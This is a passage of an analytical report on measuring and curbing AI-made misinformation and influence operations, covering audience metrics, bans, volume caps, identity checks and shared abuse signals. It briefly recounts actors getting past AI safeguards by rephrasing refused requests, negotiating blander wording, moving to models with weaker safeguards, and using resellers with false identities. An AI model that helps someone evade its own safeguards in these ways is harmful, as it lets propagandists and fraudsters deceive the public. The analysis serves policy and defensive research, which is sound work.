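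The AI-made posts came from accounts with fewer followers on average, but the posts got more views, reposts and likes. A later version of the paper, which uses a different model to classify the posts, has similar results.

| | 2025 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 91,452 | 82,076 |
| AI-made posts | 4,577 (5.0%) | 6,024 (7.3%) |
| Average followers, AI-made posts | 585,671 | 596,041 |
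| Average followers, other posts | 950,660 | 881,884 |
| Extra views for AI-made posts, adjusted | 10% | 12% |
| Extra reposts, adjusted | 11% | 16% |
| Extra likes, adjusted | 34% | 19% |

The adjusted figures allow for the type of media and the account's number of followers, age and verification status, among other things. Without adjustment, AI-made posts in the later version averaged 2.8 million views, 40% more than other posts. They made up 7.3% of all posts, so they received about 10% of the views.

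The "smaller" accounts average almost as many followers as the biggest known Fish Food account. A few very large accounts can greatly raise an average, though, so the typical "smaller" account may have far fewer.

The 2025 version also gives the average number of posts per author, 1.55 for AI-made posts and 2.78 for others. By the same reasoning as for the 2024 election tweets, an average of 1.55 means that at least 69% of the accounts were needed to produce 80% of the AI-made posts. The same passage swaps the two groups' follower figures, so it may have swapped these averages too, but even an average of 2.78 would require at least 44% of the accounts. Either way, the corrected AI-made posts were spread across many accounts. Some of those accounts may share an owner, though, and a prolific account that nobody reads would hardly appear in the data.

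### How selection could make AI-made posts look viral

A post enters these data only if somebody writes a note about it and enough other people rate the note helpful. People can't write notes about posts they never see, so the Fish Food tweet, with 57 views, would probably never have received one. The data therefore leave out most of the posts that failed to attract an audience, and small accounts probably have the most of these.

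Suppose little-known accounts publish 10,000 misleading AI-made posts. Of these, 9,900 get 100 views each and the other 100 get 3 million each. Famous accounts publish 10,000 misleading posts made without AI, which get 1 million views each. If only posts with at least 500,000 views receive notes, the data will contain 100 AI-made posts averaging 3 million views and 10,000 others averaging 1 million. AI-made posts will look three times as viral as the others, even though the full 10,000 averaged about 30,000 views.

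AI doesn't have to make posts any more popular for this to happen. The difference in accounts and the selection of posts are enough.

Adjusting for followers should remove some of this effect, but the researchers' model probably adjusts too little. In the model described in the 2025 version, each extra follower raises expected views by the same tiny percentage, however many followers the account already has. If the later version treats followers the same way, its estimates imply that going from 827 followers to 600,000 would raise expected views by only about 2%. This figure may be so low partly because a small account's post gets into the data only after it has become popular.

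Drolsbach and Pröllochs acknowledge that their data may favour visible or controversial posts and can't establish cause and effect.

The Community Notes finding therefore conflicts with Fish Food less than it seems. Fish Food includes tweets that failed to spread, while the Community Notes data contain mostly posts that did spread. The Fish Food tweets were also short political comments, whereas most of the AI-made posts with notes contained images or videos, and about 30% were about entertainment. An entertaining video may well spread further beyond an account's followers than a comment on Ukraine.

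Even if AI does add 12% to a post's views, that is negligible compared with the differences between accounts. Follower counts probably predict well how many views an operation's text posts get on average, but they won't predict the occasional image that reaches millions of people from a small account.

### Upvotes on Moltbook

Attention was also more concentrated than output on Moltbook. According to *Let There Be Claws*, the Gini coefficient was 0.992 for upvotes received by agents, compared with 0.601 for posts. The top 1% of accounts, about 150, got 97.0% of all upvotes.

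However, upvotes may be a poor measure of attention on this site. One post received 886,840 upvotes, although only 15,083 accounts in the data posted or commented. The public data don't identify the voters, so it is unclear whether hundreds of thousands of otherwise silent agents voted for the post or somebody inflated the count.

Leaving out the 16 accounts with the most upvotes lowers the Gini coefficient to 0.837, still well above the figure for posts. Attention therefore seems more concentrated than output, though perhaps not by as much as the headline figure suggests.

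The first 25% of agents to post also received far more upvotes, an average of 1,692 each compared with 1.9 for the last 25%. The later agents had less time to collect upvotes, and the researchers didn't correct for this. They also can't tell whether early attention led to more attention or the early agents posted better material.

### Views of AI-made misinformation in Europe

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) comes closest to directly measuring the audience for misleading AI output. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The posts were about health, climate change, migration, national politics and the war in Ukraine.

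The researchers drew a random sample of 500 posts from each platform in each country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. Professional fact-checkers then decided which posts were misleading and which of those contained AI-made images or video.

AI-made posts accounted for 24% of the misinformation on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X and 2.6% on Instagram. The fact-checkers found no AI-made misinformation on LinkedIn. Because of how the researchers chose the sample, these percentages are roughly shares of views rather than of posts, so even thousands of AI-made videos that nobody watched would hardly change them.

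About 25% of the relevant posts in the TikTok sample were misinformation, so AI-made misinformation made up about 6% of what people saw there on these topics. The same calculation gives about 0.5% for X. The true figures may be higher, especially on X, because the fact-checkers didn't try to identify AI-written text. But half of the search terms often appear in misleading posts, which may have raised the share of misinformation.

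The AI-made misinformation in the sample had about 34 million views, 69% of them on TikTok. This total covers only the sampled posts, not whole platforms. The results are grouped by platform, so they don't show whether a few accounts received most of the views.

One example is a YouTube channel that posts only AI-made videos of an invented doctor, "Dr. Isabela Navarro". The channel had 27,800 subscribers, but its video claiming that honey raises testosterone had 61,700 views, or 2.2 per subscriber. That is about nine times the rate of the most popular Fish Food tweet. A ranking by subscribers would underestimate this channel's reach.

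Dividing by followers can mislead in the other direction. On X, accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation got almost ten times as many interactions per post per follower as credible ones, but the credible accounts averaged about nine times as many followers. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1,400 interactions per post for the unreliable accounts and 1,300 for the credible ones. The rate per follower helps show whether a platform favours misleading accounts, but it doesn't show which accounts have the larger audience.

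### The Breakout Scale

Investigators of influence operations often can't add up an audience, because the content is spread over several platforms, websites and perhaps a radio station. Many use the scale that Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020), which is also the basis for Anthropic's reach ratings. The scale rates an operation by how far its content travels, using evidence that outsiders can observe.

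*The Breakout Scale* defines Category Two as content that reaches either one community on several platforms or several communities on one platform. Category Three content reaches several communities on several platforms, and Category Four content is carried by mainstream media. Category Five covers amplification by celebrities, and Category Six covers content that provokes a policy response or calls for violence.

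The scale ignores audience size, so an operation with few followers can be rated above one run by a much more popular network. OpenAI put Fish Food at the top of Category Three, although Rybar, the network behind it, has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. Another Russian-linked operation had one Facebook page with about 3,000 followers and three with almost none. OpenAI rated it higher, at the low end of Category Four, because African news websites published its articles under the name of a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who doesn't seem to exist.

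*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale works for operations that aim to go viral but has limits for those that don't need wide exposure. For example, in one of Anthropic's cases, an Iranian opposition group used AI to impersonate a real activist in private conversations with his contacts. The operation was rated Category Two, but deceiving a few dozen contacts inside Iran could do more harm than a tweet with thousands of views.

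### Little engagement, except through state media

Most of the influence content Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. The widest reach came through state media, including radio and global television. Daily radio broadcasts put the operation in the Central African Republic two categories above the French agency's network, despite the agency's thousands of articles.

However, Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low reach partly reflects early detection and doesn't show how many people they would otherwise have reached.

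The reach of the state media outlets is also hard to attribute to AI. The Central African station was on the air long before the operator used Claude, and many of its listeners would presumably have tuned in anyway. The size of its audience indicates how many people might have heard the AI-written material, but not how many more heard propaganda because of AI.

SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) likewise argues that measuring the effect of any influence operation means estimating how people's behaviour differed from what it would have been without the operation. On this view, audience figures are useful only if they help with that estimate.

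Some audience figures are also fake. The Malaysian platform let its operator set how many artificial views each target should get, and Anthropic saw a request to give the prime minister's account a million. Counting artificial views in a ranking would favor whoever bought the most of them.

### Choosing between the rankings

Output is the better measure for anyone whose workload grows with each item, such as a platform's moderators or a provider looking for automated abuse. It is also available sooner, because a provider can count what a customer generates before anyone sees it.

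Articles with few human readers can also matter if search engines or AI models use them. The French agency wrote its articles partly to improve its sites' search rankings, and the Pravda network may be writing for AI models. If a chatbot repeats a claim from a page with ten visitors, thousands of people may see the claim, but a ranking by page views would put that page near the bottom.

Audience is a better guide than output to which falsehoods the public has seen and which to correct first. The ranking can still depend on whether one counts views or people. If users of the Chinese studio's dating apps read most of its messages, the studio had far more views than the top Fish Food tweet, though it may well have reached fewer people. Neither count measures how much money the victims lost.

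For chatbots the two measures are nearly the same, because each answer usually has one reader.

A record of widely shared posts, which can be measured with an h-index, is a good predictor of who will spread the most misinformation next. A new producer has no such record, so the best early clues are how much content it generates and how many people follow the accounts that publish it.

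## Acting against heavy producers and estimating the effect

A provider or platform that has identified a heavy producer can shut it out, but the producer may come back under a new account, switch to another provider or download an open-weight model. The benefit therefore depends on two numbers. Let s be the share of all misleading output that the removed producers would otherwise have generated, and r the fraction of that output that they replace. The share of misleading output that removal prevents is:

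s × (1 − r)

Suppose the removed producers account for 70% of misleading output. If they replace 10% of that output, removing them prevents 63% of all misleading output. If they replace half, it prevents 35%, and if they replace 90%, only 7%.

Producers probably differ a lot in how much of their removed output they would replace, so it is better to calculate the effect for each one and add up the results. Suppose a state-backed operation generates 50% of misleading output and would replace 90% of it, while a group of amateur scammers generates 20% and would replace 10%. Removing the operation would prevent 5% of the total and removing the scammers would prevent 18%, so the heaviest producer isn't always the best target.

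The value of r also depends on the period measured. If a ban stops an operation for the two weeks before an election and the operation then resumes at full strength, r is 96% over the year but zero during those two weeks.

### What suspending Twitter's supersharers would have done

The best estimates of this kind come from Twitter, and they assume that nobody would replace the removed links. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues used only data from August 2020 to identify the 1,639 people who shared 80% of that month's fake news links. Suspending them then would have removed 66.8% of the fake news links that the panel shared from September to November. That is less than the 80% obtained with hindsight, but still a large effect from suspending a quarter of one percent of the panel.

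The researchers point out that suspended users might have carried on from other accounts. If those users had replaced half of their links, the reduction would have been 33%.

The effect on readers would also have been smaller than the effect on output. Supersharers supplied 24.4% of the fake news available to their average follower, and only 5.2% of the panel followed a supersharer.

Suspending supersharers would also have removed a lot of ordinary political news, since the average supersharer posted nearly five links to other political news for every fake news link.

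Twitter had suspended 23% of the supersharers by December 2021, but 85% of those suspensions came in January 2021, after the election.

### Producers who carried on elsewhere

Nobody appears to have measured r for misleading AI output. The published cases show that replacement happens, but not how much.

Anthropic found the Kenyan tweet writer through a tip from OpenAI about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's own platform, which suggests that OpenAI had already acted against someone who then came back. Anthropic doesn't say whether the actor had used both models all along or moved to Claude after a ban, and only the move would count as replacement.

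The operation against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, is a clearer case. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her that used six lines of attack. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, and the report covered five of the six lines. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online, but they did not appear to come from its models.

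ChatGPT's refusal may have delayed the campaign by a couple of weeks at most. The campaign had almost no audience. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and the YouTube videos had single-digit views. According to the user's own report, platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Those takedowns probably limited the campaign more than the refusal did, though many such campaigns attract few viewers even when nobody intervenes.

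Companies that collect Claude's replies to train their own models have also adapted quickly. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to its second pool. After the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model got in their way, employees of another Chinese company, Zhipu, switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. These companies have far more money than most propagandists, so their replacement rates are likely unusually high.

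The published cases are also a biased sample, because investigators may write a case study about an actor who returns after a ban but have nothing to write about one who gives up. An estimate of r from these cases would therefore be too high.

A provider can't measure r from its own records, because it sees only the actors who return to its service and whom it recognises. If investigators know which websites and social media accounts an operation runs, they can get a better estimate by counting its misleading posts for a month before the ban and a month after. They would need to compare the change with that of similar operations that weren't banned, since output also falls when an election is over or a client stops paying. They would also have to look for new websites and accounts, and ask the platforms not to act against the old ones during the count, which platforms may reasonably refuse.

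### What each measure acts on

Banning is only one of the options. The others act on different units and burden different legitimate users.

| Measure | What it acts on | Main advantage | Legitimate users it could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | One account, or all accounts linked to an actor | Stops output immediately | People who share an account or key with the offender |
| Volume cap | An account or API key | Requires no judgement about content | Newsrooms, translators, popular apps |
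| Review above a threshold | A heavy customer's key or deployment | A person looks before anyone loses access | Marketing firms, newsrooms with confidential drafts |
| Identity check | The person or company behind an account | Makes it harder to return | Dissidents and exiled journalists |
| Shared signals | An actor, across several providers | Makes it harder to switch provider | Anyone whom one provider banned by mistake |
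| Correction | The model, or instructions that many agents share | Reaches every user at once | Novelists, satirists, fact-checkers |

A ban works best when the provider can link an actor's accounts, since the actor will use any that the provider missed. Anthropic says it tries to attribute resellers' accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

The effect of a ban also depends on whether it falls on an AI account or a publishing account. An actor who loses access to a model keeps all his followers and can send them text from another model the next day. If he loses an X account with 600,000 followers, he has to build a new audience, which is much harder than switching models. Platforms are therefore probably better placed than AI providers to reduce reach.

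### Volume caps

In the University at Buffalo's press release, David Lazer, who worked on the study of the 2016 election, proposed a "speed limit" on sharing. He argued that people who share a lot also tend to share a lot of misinformation, so a limit would dramatically reduce misinformation without anyone having to judge the content.

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues later tested the idea on their 2020 data by counting the retweets that different daily limits would have blocked.

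| Daily retweet limit | Supersharers affected | Heaviest sharers of other political news affected | Supersharers' fake news removed | Supersharers' other content removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.7% | 47.7% | 42.4% | 45.6% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 20.9% | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| 200 | 34.7% | 7.7% | 12.5% | 14.7% |

Supersharers shared 80% of the fake news, so a limit of 50 would have removed about a third of the panel's total, half as much as suspending the August group. Every limit would have removed a slightly larger proportion of supersharers' other content than of their fake news.

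The limit of 50 would have affected 0.9% of ordinary panel members, or about 6,000 people in a panel of 664,391. Only about 1,850 of them would have been supersharers, though many of the others would have hit the limit rarely.

Caps work on people who post by hand from one account but are much weaker against a program with many accounts. Under a limit of 50 posts per account, a program with about 120 accounts could publish as many posts a day as all the supersharers' fake news links combined. The Malaysian operation had about a thousand accounts.

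A few large customers send most API requests, so any per-key cap low enough to restrain a propagandist would also block popular apps, a translation firm with a big contract, or a newsroom on election night.

On 8 February 2026, Moltbook limited agents in their first 24 hours to three posts, 20 comments and one new community. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the week before with the week after and found that the average new agent's first-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0. But first-day posts fell by only 5.6%, from 3.78 to 3.57. That average is above the limit of three, so either Moltbook didn't fully enforce the rule or the researchers' first day doesn't match Moltbook's 24-hour window.

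The cap limited each account's activity but not the number of accounts, and the number of new agents rose from 24,478 to 68,629. Multiplying these counts by the averages per agent shows that new agents' total first-day actions fell by about 66%, compared with 88% per agent, while their total first-day posts rose from about 93,000 to 245,000.

Even much of the 66% may be due to other causes. Commenting on the site had peaked between 4 and 6 February, just before the cap, with 2.2 million comments in a single day. The wave of agents that posted little besides cryptocurrency token commands came right after the cap. These agents would have commented very little even without a cap.

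### A topic filter and a puzzle

On 14 February, Moltbook added a line to its instructions telling agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its main community. Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% in a week, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that cryptocurrency's share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because overall posting also declined. By these figures, posts on all other subjects fell by about 79%, so most of the 83% drop probably had nothing to do with the new rule.

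By the week before 25 February, cryptocurrency's share had dropped to 15.1%, which looks more like a real effect. The following week it jumped to 53.1%. Moltbook had just started requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle before a post became public and, at the same time, relaxed its rules on following other agents. Total posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the puzzle failed to reduce spam or cryptocurrency posts.

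The puzzle may have worked better than that. Only 27.6% of posts passed it, compared with 60.3% marked as verified the week before. As a result, the number of verified posts per day rose by only about 19%, from roughly 7,300 to 8,700. If unverified posts stayed hidden, readers saw far less of the surge than the total suggests. The researchers don't report how much of the verified content was spam.

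### Reviewing heavy customers

A provider could instead use volume only to decide whom to look at. Suppose it has 100,000 business customers, and 1,000 of them generate enough text for publication to exceed its threshold. Of those 1,000, 20 are deceivers. Software scans the output of all 1,000 and flags customers who seem to be running a deceptive operation.

| Customers above the threshold | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
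|---|---|---|---|
| Newsrooms | 250 | 4% | 10 |
| Translation firms | 250 | 2% | 5 |
| Marketing firms | 480 | 10% | 48 |
| Deceivers | 20 | 90% | 18 |

The software flags 81 customers, and 63 of them (78%) are legitimate. The flag rates are invented, but such false alarms are easy to imagine. A newsroom quotes false claims to report on them, and a translation firm may have a client who studies propaganda. A marketing firm writes dozens of similar posts in the voices of different people, as a fake grassroots campaign does.

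If the provider banned everyone the software flagged, it would ban 18 deceivers and 63 legitimate businesses. If staff reviewed all 81 first, and banned 90% of the deceivers and 5% of the rest, the provider would ban about 16 deceivers and three legitimate businesses.

The effect on misleading output now depends on detection as well as replacement. If d is the share of the heavy producers' output that comes from those the provider actually catches, the output prevented is:

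s × d × (1 − r)

Suppose the 20 deceivers produce equal shares of 70% of all misleading output, and each replaces half of its own output after a ban. Automatic bans would prevent 31.5% of all misleading output, and bans after human review would prevent about 28%. Human review seems better, because it spares 60 businesses from a ban while preventing only about three percentage points less.

The threshold keeps the work manageable. If the provider scanned all 100,000 customers and the software wrongly flagged 3% of them, staff would have to examine about 3,000 false alarms. But deceivers can avoid review by staying below the threshold. The man in Bangladesh spread his requests so thinly across his 29 accounts that each would stay below almost any threshold. The provider would have to link his accounts and add up their output before applying the threshold.

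Some flagged marketing firms are not entirely innocent. The Kenyan actor worked for retail brands as well as in politics, so could belong in either of the last two rows of the table.

### Identity checks

If customers have to prove who they are, a banned actor needs a new identity as well as a new email address. Banks already check customers' identities under "know your customer" rules, which aim to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes two versions for AI. Cloud companies could check the developers who rent computing power from them, or AI companies could check the people who use their models.

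*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the first version, in which cloud companies verify large customers and keep usage logs tied to their identities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests the second for users who want access to "dual-use" capabilities, those that could do serious harm if misused. Neither proposal was designed for misleading content, and a propagandist can write a fake news story without dual-use capabilities or the computing power needed to train a leading model.

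Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a physical identity document before using its more advanced models through the API, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. If such a rule had applied to each of the 29 accounts held by the man in Bangladesh, he would have needed 29 documents to verify them all at once, or nearly seven years to do it with one.

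Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) overstates the effect of the identity-verification rule when it says the rule completely shut down the bulk trade in accounts. Anthropic's September report describes a reseller, secretly owned by the Chinese company MiniMax, that offers access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's checks are more selective. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to show a government-issued photo ID and take a live selfie when they access certain capabilities or during routine checks. A company spokesman described a narrower use in SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), saying the updated policy applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Anthropic can also require identification from users whose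 accounts show signs of illicit resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't provide it.

A selfie check should be harder to defeat than the phone verification that the Iranian propaganda staff passed using foreign numbers. But resellers already create accounts with false identities, and an actor can pay someone else to complete the check. Some deceivers are businesses that could pass with genuine documents, such as the French agency and the Turkish company behind the Malaysian operation. Identification wouldn't stop them from opening an account, though it might make a ban harder to evade.

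Privacy is the main objection. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the policy covers templates of a user's facial geometry, which may count as biometric information under state privacy laws. The contractor Persona holds users' documents and selfies. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images and uses them only to confirm identity, but Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention. According to SC Media, users have criticised Persona's data retention and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel.

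Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, objects to compulsory identification in general because stored documents attract thieves. He cites a breach in Belgium that exposed the data of about 1.2 million people through a company serving municipal recycling centres. That company wasn't doing identity checks for AI, but the risk is similar for any firm that stores passports.

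Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that the practical and privacy problems are worse for AI use than for AI training. A cloud company that checks developers deals with a few large customers who book long computing jobs, while an AI provider handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs. Monitoring individual requests also reveals far more about people than monitoring a training run does. An exiled journalist who is willing to show a passport to rent a server may still object strongly if a company can connect that passport to every draft.

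Restricting the checks to high-volume customers would avoid much of this, because most of them are companies that already give their names to suppliers. But Huxiu notes that the consumer rules that drew the complaints in June did not cover business customers. Checking the few thousand heaviest API customers makes more sense for reducing mass-produced deception than checking people who chat with an assistant a few times a day.

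Identity checks can also push users to open-weight models. Wallstreetcn quotes a user who responded to ChatGPT's identity prompt by suggesting a switch to a local model. A propagandist could do the same. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI at the point of use and found none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, as the Chinese operators did with DeepSeek and Qwen.

### Sharing signals between providers

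Anthropic might not have found the Kenyan actor without OpenAI's tip. Providers can share domains, account names and other traces of an operation without revealing all of a customer's prompts. Anthropic shared its findings on the Chinese dating apps with the other AI labs whose models the studio used, and with Apple and Google, which ran the app stores.

Suppose again that heavy producers account for 70% of misleading output. When one provider bans them, they replace half of that output (r = 50%), 30% through other providers and 20% through open-weight models, so the bans prevent 35% of all misleading output. If every provider recognised and refused them, r would fall to 20% and the bans would prevent 56%. Some of those refused would switch to open-weight models, however. If half of the output that had gone to other providers moved there, r would be 35% and the bans would prevent 45.5%, still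 substantially more than when only one provider acts.

However, sharing also spreads mistakes, such as the bans that Anthropic later reversed. A translation firm that one provider bans by mistake can switch to another the same day, but if all providers act on the same signal, the firm loses access to every leading commercial model. Providers that receive a shared signal should therefore investigate, as Anthropic did in Kenya, rather than ban automatically.

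### Correcting the model or its instructions

Removing a popular chatbot that makes unintentional errors can increase the total number of false answers. In the earlier example of three assistants, shutting down A replaced its 35 false answers with about 117 from the other two, so r was 3.3. Halving A's error rate instead would cut the total by about 21% if its users stayed.

Correcting the model affects everyone who uses it, including people with good reasons to write something false. If a provider trains its model to refuse to write fabricated news stories, a novelist or a teacher preparing a media literacy class may also get a refusal. A determined deceiver can often get around the refusal by rephrasing the request. When Claude identified one of the Malaysian operation's documents as political defamation, the operator negotiated blander wording and continued.

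Correction is least effective for open-weight models. The company that released one can publish a better version, but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Ansari adds that further training can remove the restrictions built into a model.

Many separate agents may also follow the same instructions, so changing those instructions can affect all of them. Moltbook's agents fetch a shared file on each visit and follow it. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote this file and included the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". Posts then fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616 a day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall directly to that line.

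The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the drop suggests. The researchers have only four days of data after the change, and they don't know exactly when it happened, because they relied on archived copies of the file. The rewritten file also told agents to answer replies to their own posts first, and relaxed the rules on following again. Posting had been unusually high since the changes of 25 February. The new rate of 17,616 posts a day was still 45% higher than in the week before those changes, so part of the fall may be the end of a surge.

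Even if the new line caused the whole reduction, it worked because the agents' owners had told them to follow Moltbook's file. An owner who wanted to flood the site could have told an agent to ignore it. Cryptocurrency posts still made up 48.4% of posts in the main community afterwards, down from 55.2%.
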